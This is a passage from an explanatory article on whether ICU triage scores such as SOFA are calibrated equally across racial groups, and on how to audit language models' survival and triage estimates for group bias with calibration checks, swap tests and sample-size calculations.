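| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also gave lower priority to some patients with serious chronic illness. In a severe shortage, only patients in the first band would get a bed, so a patient with a score of 7 would get one in New York but not in Pennsylvania.

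### Predicted and observed deaths

Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, checked SOFA's calibration in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. Of these patients, 27,644 were Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. LAPS2, a score based on laboratory tests, was better calibrated but erred in the same directions.

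SOFA doesn't come with a predicted death rate for each score, so Sarkar and colleagues also tested two scoring systems that do, using the records of about 167,000 patients. They tested APACHE IVa on patients from across the United States and OASIS on patients from one Boston hospital.

| Patients | APACHE IVa: predicted deaths | Observed | OASIS: predicted deaths | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
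| Black | 11.9% | 8.0% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 8.7% | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| White | 11.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Asian | 11.8% | 9.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% |

Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group. If the error were the same for everyone, it wouldn't change who had priority. But with APACHE IVa, observed deaths were 67% of predicted deaths for Black patients and 76% for white patients. Suppose that these ratios held at every level of risk and that a hospital refused intensive care to anyone with a predicted risk of death above 30%. It would refuse a Black patient with a true risk of 21%, whose predicted risk would be 31%, but admit a white patient with a true risk of 22%, whose predicted risk would be 29%.

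Miller and colleagues looked for the same effect in the SOFA bands, using 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals. Black and white patients had nearly the same scores, with a median of 4 in both groups. But in Pennsylvania's first band, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. That was 302 deaths among Black patients, where the white patients' rate would have produced about 420. The records come from the same national database as Sarkar's APACHE IVa figures, so the two results are not independent. Ashana's patients came from elsewhere.

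White patients were also more likely to have a do-not-resuscitate order or another limit on their care, which could have raised their death rate. The racial difference remained when Miller and colleagues excluded patients with these limits.

### How many patients would lose their place

Miller and colleagues estimated how many Black patients SOFA would wrongly give lower priority. They raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the level at which Black patients who qualified for a bed died as often as white patients who qualified. In a severe shortage under Pennsylvania's bands, this change would provide beds for 2,601 more stays by Black patients, or 15.6% of the total. In a similar simulation, Ashana and colleagues estimated that SOFA would wrongly keep 9.4% of all Black patients out of the first band.

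Miller's figure is probably too high because it comes from matching the average death rate of everyone in the first band, including many patients with scores of 0 or 1 who would get a bed under any rule. This is the infra-marginality problem again, since the patients who matter are those close to the cut-off. New York's first band includes scores of 6 and 7 and Pennsylvania's doesn't, so subtracting Miller's published figures for Pennsylvania from those for New York isolates patients with those scores. Among them, 9.4% of Black patients and 11.1% of white patients died. At a score of 8, the rates were 15.5% and 16.6%.

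Among white patients, moving from a score of 6 or 7 to a score of 8 adds 5.5 percentage points to the death rate, about three times the racial gap at 6 or 7. Near this cut-off, SOFA therefore seems to overstate a Black patient's illness by about half a point. Adjusting for differences between hospitals would probably widen the gap somewhat. On these figures, a Black patient with a score of 6 should go ahead of a white patient with a 6, but not clearly ahead of a white patient with a 5. The miscalibration is real, but it would displace fewer people than the published simulations suggest. It may not exist at scores of 9 to 11, where the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher for Black patients (26.2%) than for white patients (23.8%).

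### Kidneys and age

Among SOFA's six components, creatinine is the most likely source of the racial miscalibration. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients with the same kidney function, and in Miller's data 20% of Black patients and 12% of white patients had a history of kidney disease. Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same number of kidney points (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95). Ashana and colleagues found that removing creatinine from the score reduced the miscalibration but didn't eliminate it.

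Sarkar and colleagues suggest a general explanation. SOFA scores every abnormal reading as if it were new. Suppose a woman's chronic kidney disease gives her two points on an ordinary day, and pneumonia now adds five. Her total of seven puts her in Pennsylvania's second band, behind a man whose pneumonia is just as bad but whose kidneys are normal. Chronic kidney disease may well reduce her chance of survival, but not necessarily by as much as sudden kidney failure with the same two-point score would.

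Creatinine can't be the only cause, because APACHE IVa and LAPS2 have the same problem to some degree. Another likely cause for SOFA is age, which the score doesn't include. The Black patients in Miller's study were almost eight years younger on average. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 severely ill patients at 22 hospitals, found that each decade of life raised the risk of death by the same amount as 2.6 additional SOFA points. A score that combined SOFA with age was better calibrated than SOFA alone among Black, Hispanic and white patients, although disparities remained. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, the difference between Black and white patients also shrank but did not disappear.

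The racial gap therefore comes partly from an age gap, because the scores make younger patients of every race look sicker than they are. A crisis standard could correct some of the racial gap by counting age, without using race. But it would then openly give older patients lower priority, which many people would object to for other reasons.

### Results that disagree

Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, scored 1,127 patients at two Florida hospitals for SOFA and chronic illness. They found no association between race and priority. After adjustment, Black patients' priority scores were 1.00 times those of white patients (interval 0.89 to 1.12). This doesn't contradict the other studies, because they compared patients' priority but not their survival. Black and white patients in Miller's study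 also had similar priority, and the problem was that Black patients in the first band survived more often than white patients in it.

A score can also rank patients well within each group and still be miscalibrated between groups. If a hospital added one point to every Black patient's score, the scores would still rank Black patients by severity just as well. Sarkar and colleagues found that SOFA ranked patients about equally well within the Black and white groups in both of their databases, but this is little evidence that the score is calibrated between them.

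The most recent evidence is more favourable. An updated score, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 with new cut-offs for several organs. Its developers validated it on more than three million admissions but did not report its performance by race. A preprint, *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), reports similar calibration across the recorded racial groups among 64,015 patients at the Boston hospital that had supplied Sarkar's OASIS data. Among patients with SOFA scores of 0 to 7 in Sarkar's older records from the same hospital, 5.6% of Black patients and 7.9% of white patients had died.

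However, one patient in seven had no recorded race, perhaps in some cases because the patient was too ill to answer questions on arrival. These patients died at almost twice the overall rate, and SOFA-2 badly underestimated their risk. If many of them belonged to one racial group, the apparent equality could be misleading. The age gap also persisted. Patients aged 75 or over had about 1.5 times the predicted odds of death, and those under 45 had about two-thirds of the predicted odds.

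### Massachusetts changes its rule

Massachusetts published its crisis standards on 7 April 2020. They converted the SOFA score into one to four points and added two or four more for serious chronic illness. A total of 1 or 2 meant the highest priority, and 6 to 8 the lowest. Advocates objected that chronic illness was more common among minority groups and people with disabilities. The state's revised standards of 20 April replaced the chronic illness score with a physician's judgment of whether the patient was likely to die of existing conditions within one or five years. This met the objection to counting particular illnesses, but it again relied on physicians' private estimates, which a score is meant to avoid.

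Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, analysed 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals had scored in case they needed to ration intensive care. Twelve of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%), a difference that was only just significant (*P* = 0.046). The calibration test found no problem for Black or white patients, but with only 79 Black patients it could easily have missed a problem.

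The Black patients may have been sicker, since 72% of them had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the white patients. If so, the score was working as intended when it gave more of them low priority. The disparity would then be a reason to object to ranking patients by survival at all when some groups arrive sicker because of poverty or poor access to care, but not evidence that the hospitals applied the rule unequally.

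Riviello and colleagues also simulated a shortage in which only the highest-priority group received ventilators. Of 244 patients who had actually been on a ventilator, 76 who survived would have died without one. A lottery for the same number of ventilators would have led to 88 such deaths, with no clear benefit to any racial group. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) reviews other proposals, including dropping creatinine, replacing it with the kidney marker cystatin C, and reserving some beds for patients from disadvantaged areas. It also notes that there were still no federal guidelines, which left each state to decide whether to change anything.

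### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

A well-calibrated score can still mislead if it predicts something other than the criterion. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. A high score was an advantage here because it brought more care. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

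The score predicted a patient's future health costs, not illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them when they were equally ill. Because the score predicted costs accurately for both groups, checking it against actual costs would have missed the bias that a check against illness revealed. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

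The crisis standards had a milder version of this problem. Massachusetts wanted to save years of life as well as lives, but SOFA only helps predict whether a patient will survive the present illness. Even a perfectly calibrated SOFA score would be of little use for predicting how long a patient would live after going home.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Even a score that is calibrated for the right outcome can produce more errors in one group than in another. Suppose a score gives every patient either a 10% or a 50% risk of dying with treatment, and both figures are exactly right on average in each group below. The unit puts everyone with a 50% risk at the back of the queue.

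| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Given a 50% risk | 20 (10 die) | 60 (30 die) |
| Given a 10% risk | 80 (8 die) | 40 (4 die) |
| Overall death rate | 18% | 34% |
| Would survive, but sent to the back | 10 of 82 (12%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Would die, but kept at the front | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |

Among patients who would survive with treatment, those in group B are almost four times as likely to lose their place. The score is calibrated, and the unit treats everyone with the same risk the same way, but more B patients lose their place because more of them have a 50% risk.

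Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that this conflict is general. If two groups have different death rates, a calibrated score can't also make both kinds of error equally often in each group, unless it predicts perfectly. Chouldechova's version follows from a short formula. Let *p* be a group's death rate, *v* the share of patients at the back who would die, and *m* the share of deaths that the score misses by keeping the patient at the front. The share of survivors sent to the back is then

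*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

In the table, *v* is 50% in both groups. If *m* were also the same in both, the first term would still be larger for B, so a larger share of B's survivors would be sent to the back.

The unit could equalize one error by changing its threshold for B. If it moved 44 of the 60 B patients with a 50% risk to the front, only 12% of B's survivors would be at the back, as in group A. But A patients with the same 50% risk would still be at the back, which is a threshold gap. The other error would also get worse, because 76% of the B patients who would die even with treatment would now be at the front, compared with 44% in A.

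Choosing a single test of fairness therefore means choosing which of these inequalities to accept. If the agreed rule is to rank patients by their chance of survival, calibration is the more natural choice, because it tests whether the same estimate means the same chance in each group. Unequal error rates would not show that anyone had broken the rule, but they do show which patients the score's mistakes harm. A hospital that checked only calibration would not find out that 45% of B's survivors had lost their place.

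A more informative score than SOFA could reduce both errors without separate thresholds for the two groups. In Ashana's study, when one patient died and another survived, SOFA gave the higher score to the one who died only about 68% of the time. LAPS2 did so about 76% of the time.

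## Language models' estimates of survival and risk

Unlike SOFA, a language model has no published formula, and it uses the whole note, including any mention of race or sex. An auditor therefore has to test whether the model gives the same prognosis to patients who differ only in group. This test does not measure whether the model's estimates match outcomes equally well in each group.

Suppose patients with the same recorded facts die 20% of the time in group A and 30% in group B, because B patients tend to reach hospital later and nobody records the delay. A model that gives all of them a 25% risk passes a swap test, but it overestimates the risk for A by five percentage points and underestimates it for B by five. SOFA, which ignores race, is likewise miscalibrated by race. A model that gives A patients 20% and B patients 30% is calibrated in both groups but fails the swap test.

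### Predicting deaths that had already happened

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of whether language models' prognoses vary with a patient's race. For *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, they took case reports from medical journals, removed any mention of race, and made versions in which the patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote a full medical report for each of 200 patients, including a diagnosis, treatment plan, expected cost and expected days in hospital. For another 200 patients, all of whom had died after treatment, the models read about the illness and treatment but not the outcome, and chose between "Patient died" and "Patient lived". The whole study produced 36,800 responses.

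GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death in 56.9% of answers about white patients, 57.9% about Asian patients, 59.4% about Hispanic patients and 61.3% about Black patients. GPT-4's figures were much closer together, from 31.8% for white patients to 33.4% for Black patients.

The evidence for a racial difference is weak. Each GPT-3.5 figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If those errors are independent, the 4.4-point gap between Black and white patients is about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. GPT-4's gap is about the size of its standard error. Since the same patients appeared under every race, comparing the models' answers for each patient across the four versions would be a better test.

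The design also can't show whether either model was calibrated, because every patient in the sample had died. For the same reason, the higher figure for Black patients is the more accurate one. Yang and colleagues describe both models as too optimistic because they so often predicted survival, but any good forecaster would look optimistic on a sample made up only of deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of dying, and 100 of them die. A forecaster who knew each patient's risk and had to choose would predict survival for all 1,000, and so would be wrong about all 100 who died.

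In the other experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a longer hospital stay for the white patient in 58.5% of comparisons with a Black patient. This difference may reflect different diagnoses rather than different prognoses for the same illness, because the diagnosis differed markedly by race in 21 of the 200 cases. Given identical descriptions in one case, the model diagnosed HIV in the Black patient, tuberculosis in the Asian patient and a cyst in the white patient.

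### How to ask for a prognosis

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a percentage. An auditor can also make the model choose between "lived" and "died", as in Yang's study, and repeat the question many times to see how often it answers "died". But that share isn't necessarily the model's estimate of the risk. A model that gives a 30% risk of death when asked for a number may answer "lived" every time when asked to choose, because survival is more likely. The share also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the share will usually be close to 0% or 100%.

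The auditor can also read the model's token probabilities. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt ends with a choice between A for "died" and B for "lived", the estimated risk is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the auditor should test both orders and average the model's probabilities. Some developers don't make these probabilities available.

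The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how its estimates are obtained. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, compared estimates taken from token probabilities with estimates the models stated as numbers. The models used 160,000 records from a US Census Bureau survey to estimate the chance that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated and observed rates, for four models trained to follow instructions.

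| Model | Error, token probabilities | Error, stated number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 points | 5 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21 points | 11 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27 points | 25 points |
| Yi 34B | 19 points | 22 points |

Most instruction-trained models gave better estimates when they stated a number than when the estimate came from their token probabilities, although the stated numbers ranked people slightly less well. The token probabilities were often close to 0 or 1 even when the facts left the answer uncertain, which can distort comparisons between groups. If a model gives both versions of a patient a 99% risk, a real difference between them may be too small to see. In a borderline case, a slight change may move the probability from one extreme to the other.

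Token probabilities can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that they depended heavily on which words a prompt used, their order, and how common they were. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, put the warning in their subtitle: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". (Pre-test probability is a doctor's estimate that a patient has a disease before any test.)

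Cruz and colleagues also compared calibration by race. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B showed the largest gaps, scoring Black people 17 and 13 points lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most other models showed no gap as striking, and some models without instruction training erred in the opposite direction. The result doesn't show whether the models responded to race itself or to other facts in the record, such as occupation. A swap test on the same records would help separate the two.

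Even a stated percentage may refer to something other than the patient's risk. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, tested models on 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department. Each model chose an ESI level and stated its confidence in that choice. Most were overconfident, with calibration errors from 10 to 36 points. But the researchers judged the levels against the nurse's, so a model that reproduced the nurses' undertriage of some group could still appear perfectly calibrated. The abstract doesn't break these errors down by patient group. It reports that answers varied substantially in 23% of cases when the researchers repeated the question.

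### Recent work on hospital patients

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) ran a swap test on notes from 1,001 intensive-care patients in Boston. The researchers changed the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, one at a time, and used token probabilities from eight models to predict death in hospital and length of stay. The main results by group are for length of stay, which they divided into four bands. Changing sex or ethnicity altered the most likely band in up to 23% of cases. Where the differences were statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients.

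That flip rate may reflect how poorly the models predicted length of stay. They averaged 29% accuracy on the full notes, compared with 25% for guessing, since the four bands were about equally common. When two bands have almost the same probability, a trivial change in the text can reverse their order. The average shifts by race and sex were small.

*DeVisE* also contains an example of a serious error that a swap test could miss. About 7% of the patients died in hospital. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, predicted the outcome correctly for only 28% of the full notes. Even if it missed every death, it must have wrongly predicted death for at least 65 of every 100 patients. Changing the patients' race might not change any of those predictions.

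Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, compared predictions with outcomes in each group. They gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, first-day data on 13,546 patients from the same Boston hospital. The model missed 31% of deaths among men and 22% among women. By race, it missed 25% of deaths among white patients and 19% among Black patients. The largest gap was by age, as the model missed 32% of deaths among patients aged 60 or over and 14% among younger adults.

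These are error rates, which can differ between groups even when the estimates are perfectly calibrated. For example, younger patients who die in intensive care may be more obviously ill on the first day. For calibration, Zhang and colleagues report only a Brier score for all patients together, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome.

They then tried to reduce the gaps by adding to the prompt a similar past case that the model had got wrong, along with the true outcome. The gap in missed deaths between men and women fell from 8.3 points to 0.3, and the gap between white and Black patients fell from 5.8 to 0.5. In one example, the estimated risk for a 57-year-old Asian man fell from 55% to 45%, and the model's explanation cited a tendency to overestimate risk in non-white patients. If that explanation is accurate, the model lowered his estimate because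 of his race. Such a correction may make errors more equal, but a swap test would count it as an estimate gap.

A model can also score well on group fairness because its estimates contain little information. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a conventional statistical model trained on hospital data. The models predicted transfer to intensive care within a day of emergency triage, and discharge from hospital within a day. GPT-4 was fairer than the conventional model in all 12 comparisons by race, sex and age, but a model that gave every patient the same number would get a perfect score on these fairness measures. When one patient went to intensive care and another didn't, GPT-4 gave the first patient the higher risk only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for the conventional model.

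The Brier scores in that study show why one overall figure isn't enough to judge a model. GPT-3.5 scored 0.06 on intensive-care transfers, far better than GPT-4's 0.219 (lower is better), but GPT-3.5 ranked patients hardly better than chance. A low score is easy to get when the outcome is rare. If 6% of patients need intensive care, a model that gives everyone a 0% risk scores 0.06.

*ClinicRealm*, a larger comparison from 2026, also found that language models without task-specific training were generally fairer by age, gender and race than conventional models, and that fine-tuning sometimes made disparities worse. It measured fairness by how often each group got a positive prediction and how often the model missed true cases, so its fairness results don't test calibration. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes Lang1, a language model trained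 on hospital records, whose estimates were well calibrated on five tasks. The researchers also report that it predicted readmission better than chance in every subgroup, which is a much weaker result than calibration in every subgroup.

The study with the newest models, *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), asked seven chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. The prompt described the children as alike except in sex, race, family income, or whether their home was urban or rural. The models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions, and most chose the Black or Hispanic child over the white child on most topics. Models from Western companies tended to choose the rural child, and those from Chinese companies the urban child.

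Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so some of these answers may reflect real averages. This again raises the question of statistical discrimination, which is whether a group average should count when everything else is equal. Asking "which child?" also doesn't measure how far apart the model puts the two risks, because it would give the same answer whether the difference was one point or thirty. The children were invented, so there were no outcomes to check the answers against.

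### A calibration check by group

To check calibration in each group, an auditor needs the model's estimates for real patients and a record of who died. For each group, the auditor sorts the patients into bins by estimated risk, then compares the average estimate in each bin with the share who died. Here is an example with invented numbers for 2,000 patients from group A and 200 from group B.

| Average estimate | Deaths, A | Deaths, B | 95% interval for B |
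|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 1% to 8% |
| 20% | 120 of 600 (20%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 7% to 24% |
| 50% | 200 of 400 (50%) | 15 of 40 (38%) | 24% to 53% |

The estimates for A are exactly right. For B, the observed rate is below the estimate in every bin, but each interval includes the estimate, so no single bin is enough to show an error. Across all three bins, the expected number of deaths among the 200 patients was about 37 (5 + 12 + 20), but only 26 died. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.70, with an interval from roughly 0.47 to 0.93. The model probably overestimates the risk for B, but the error could be slight or very large.

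The auditor can also summarize the pattern by fitting a line to the log-odds. If *p* is the model's estimate and *q* is the actual risk of patients who receive it, the line is

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Perfect calibration means an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means the estimates are too high throughout. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, so high risks tend to be too high and low risks too low. In the example, B has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5, so the actual odds of death are about 0.6 times the model's estimated odds at every level of risk.

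The same model might still pass a swap test if its error comes from something in the records other than the patient's group, as SOFA's error partly comes from creatinine.

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* tests a conventional risk model and includes a fairly full check of this kind. The ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black, white, female and male patients. But the average distance between estimated and observed risk was slightly larger for Black patients, at 1.5 percentage points compared with 0.8 to 1.2 in the other groups. This difference would not be visible from the ratio alone, because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others.

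Small groups give wide intervals because precision depends mainly on the number of deaths. With ten times as many B patients and the same rates, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between about 0.63 and 0.78. Asking the model about the same 200 patients a hundred times would give a steadier estimate for each patient, which helps in a swap test, but it wouldn't narrow the interval because there would still be only 26 deaths.

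Published figures for small groups should therefore be read with caution. Zhang's test data included only 154 Asian patients. If they died at the overall rate of 14.5%, about 22 of them died, and the interval around the reported 24% of deaths missed is roughly 11% to 45%. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of a purpose-built mortality model, found a calibration gap of 2.4 percentage points among 895 Black patients. If about 10% of those patients died, chance alone could produce a gap of up to two points.

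### What a sufficient study would need

No published study appears to report the calibration of a current general-purpose language model's survival estimates separately by race, sex or language. The swap tests have mostly covered other outcomes or older and smaller models, and the studies with real outcomes report error rates by group but calibration only for all patients together. It is therefore unknown whether Black and white patients for whom such a model estimates a 30% risk of death die at the same rate.

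The existing predictions for Zhang's test set could answer the question fairly well for one model at one hospital, without new data. The set included 2,073 Black patients, of whom about 300 would have died at the overall death rate. That is enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected deaths to within about 11%. Estimating it to within 10% would require about 400 deaths in each group. For smaller groups, such as Asian patients in Boston, researchers would have to combine records from several hospitals.

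The outcomes must not be in the model's training data. In preliminary tests, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could reproduce some published case reports word for word, so they used only the most recent ones. Private hospital records created after the model was trained would be even safer. The prompt should name the outcome and the period, such as death within 30 days with full treatment. Researchers should separately analyse patients with limits on their care, because some die after a decision to stop treatment.

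The study should ask the model for a percentage several times in separate conversations. It should also repeat the check with at least one other method, since a group difference that appears only in token probabilities may come from the method. It should then run the swap test on the same patients, with the group stated, changed and left out. If the estimates are miscalibrated for one group but don't change in the swap, the other facts in the chart are the likely cause. If the estimates do change, the study can compare them with the patients' outcomes to see whether the change makes them more accurate.

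Results should be broken down by patients' first language as well as by race, sex and age. Ellen and colleagues found that even SOFA-2, which uses only measurements and treatments, ranked patients less well when their first language wasn't English. A model that also uses the patient's history has more sources of error, because that history is a clinician's written account of a conversation held through an interpreter.

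## How to design a swap test that can detect a small gap

A small bias in triage can affect many patients. The net shift of 1.1 percentage points that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found would amount to about 110,000 less urgent assignments a year across France. A swap test can easily miss a gap this small, or show one that is only noise. Two studies from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, one with 1.7 million answers from language models and the other with 960, show how this can happen.

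### 1.7 million answers

The larger study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's press release *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds. The models answered questions about triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health assessment. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary by the University of California, San Francisco, adds that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

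*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the same project, describes a smaller version in more detail. It used 500 cases, each with 23 patient descriptions and a control version with none. Across the nine models pooled together, the effects on triage were small. Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients got an urgent rating 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the control. Human nurses, by contrast, tend to undertriage Black patients. The effects on mental health assessment were much larger, up to 32 points for some groups, although two physicians who reviewed examples saw no clinical reason for an assessment.

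Newer models have not clearly improved. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o did so in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. GPT-5 also assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several marginalized groups.

A swap test can detect effects as large as those on mental health without very careful statistics, but the triage effects are harder to detect. The preprint's 432,000 answers came from asking nine models four questions about each of 24 versions of 500 cases. To learn whether GPT-4o triages Black patients differently, an auditor can use only 1,000 of those answers, 500 about Black patients and 500 about the same patients without a description.

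### 960 answers

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives health advice to the public, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings, which made 60 cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a remark that could sway the advice, such as a friend playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room.

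Half of the cases had one correct answer, and the other half were borderline, with two acceptable answers. The table shows the results for race and sex. For clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, it gives the share of patients whom ChatGPT Health undertriaged. For borderline cases, it gives the share whose advice differed from the advice for the baseline version of the case.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
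|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White, clear cases | 17.0% | 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Women and men, clear cases | 17.0% | 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) |
| Black and White, borderline cases | 7.1% | 9.6% | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Women and men, borderline cases | 9.2% | 7.5% | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the first interval ranges from Black patients having half the odds of undertriage to having seven and a half times the odds. The data are compatible with no bias, a serious bias against Black patients, or a bias in their favour.

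The interval is so wide because the comparison depends on 35 undertriaged answers, 19 about Black patients and 16 about White patients. Of these, 28 came from a single scenario, an asthma attack. The published counts imply that ChatGPT Health never undertriaged anyone in nine of the 14 clear cases in this comparison, so all of the information about race came from the other five.

One peer reviewer called it notable that race and sex had no effect. In their reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues warned that the interval for race was wide because there were so few errors, and that it did not demonstrate equity. Yet in their revised discussion, quoted in the same reply, they describe the tool as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases", which their data can't support.

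### Measuring the net shift

The quantity to estimate is the net shift, the share of pairs that flip against group B minus the share that flip against group A. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs and 120 flip, 70 against B and 50 against A. The flip rate is 12% and the net shift is two percentage points against B.

McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the flips. If the patient's group has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The auditor divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, and a result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Here the result is 20/√120, or 1.83, so this audit would narrowly miss a real shift of two points.

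A swap test can't show whether a group gets worse advice unless it measures the direction of each change. The ChatGPT Health study counted any change from the baseline in its borderline cases, whether towards more or less urgent care, so its figure of 7.1% for Black patients doesn't show whether they got worse advice. Omar and colleagues ranked their nine models by a bias score, the average absolute difference between each group and the control. Even an unbiased model would score above zero, because random differences in either direction add to the score. With 500 cases, an unbiased model that changed 12% of its triage answers between identical runs would score about 1.2% on average. The nine models scored between 0.7% and 2.3% for triage, so the ranking may largely reflect noise.

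The net shift also misses opposite effects that cancel out, as when a model favours men with chest pain and women with headaches by the same amount. An auditor who suspects this should decide before the test which complaints to analyse separately.

### Keeping the pairs together

The two versions of a case should have the same clinical facts and run under the same conditions. A provider can update a model without notice, so the auditor should run both versions at about the same time, through the same service. Young and Matthews also gave both versions the same random seed, the number that starts a model's random choices. When the seeds match, chance is less likely to produce different answers. Some services ignore the seed or don't accept one. The pairs then still share a case, but their answers vary more by chance.

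In ChatGPT Health's race comparison, the prompt described Black patients as Black but gave no race for White patients, so it tested the addition of a word as well as a change of race. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, recommend filling the same slot in every version with descriptions of equal length. Their test software also includes a version with a meaningless attribute, to check whether adding any word at all changes the answer.

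The analysis also has to keep the pairs together. Omar and colleagues combined each patient description with the same 500 cases, but compared each group with the control using a test for independent groups. That test treats the large differences in urgency between cases as noise, even though both groups had the same cases.

### The number of pairs

Young and Matthews calculate the smallest average difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, as 2.80 × *s*/√*n*. Here *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. For a yes-or-no decision, each pair counts as 1 if it flips against B, −1 if it flips against A, and 0 if it doesn't flip. If *f* is the flip rate and *d* is the net shift, then *s*² = *f* − *d*², and the number of pairs needed is

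*n* = 7.85 × (*f* − *d*²)/*d*²

With a flip rate of 12%, a swap test needs about 9,400 pairs to detect a net shift of one percentage point and about 2,350 to detect a shift of two points. Halving the detectable shift roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The table gives the numbers for other flip rates, including the 28% that Guerra-Adames and colleagues found in their Boston data. Every pair must come from a different case.

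| Flip rate | Shift of 1 point | Shift of 2 points | Shift of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 970 | 150 |
| 12% | 9,400 | 2,350 | 370 |
| 28% | 22,000 | 5,500 | 870 |

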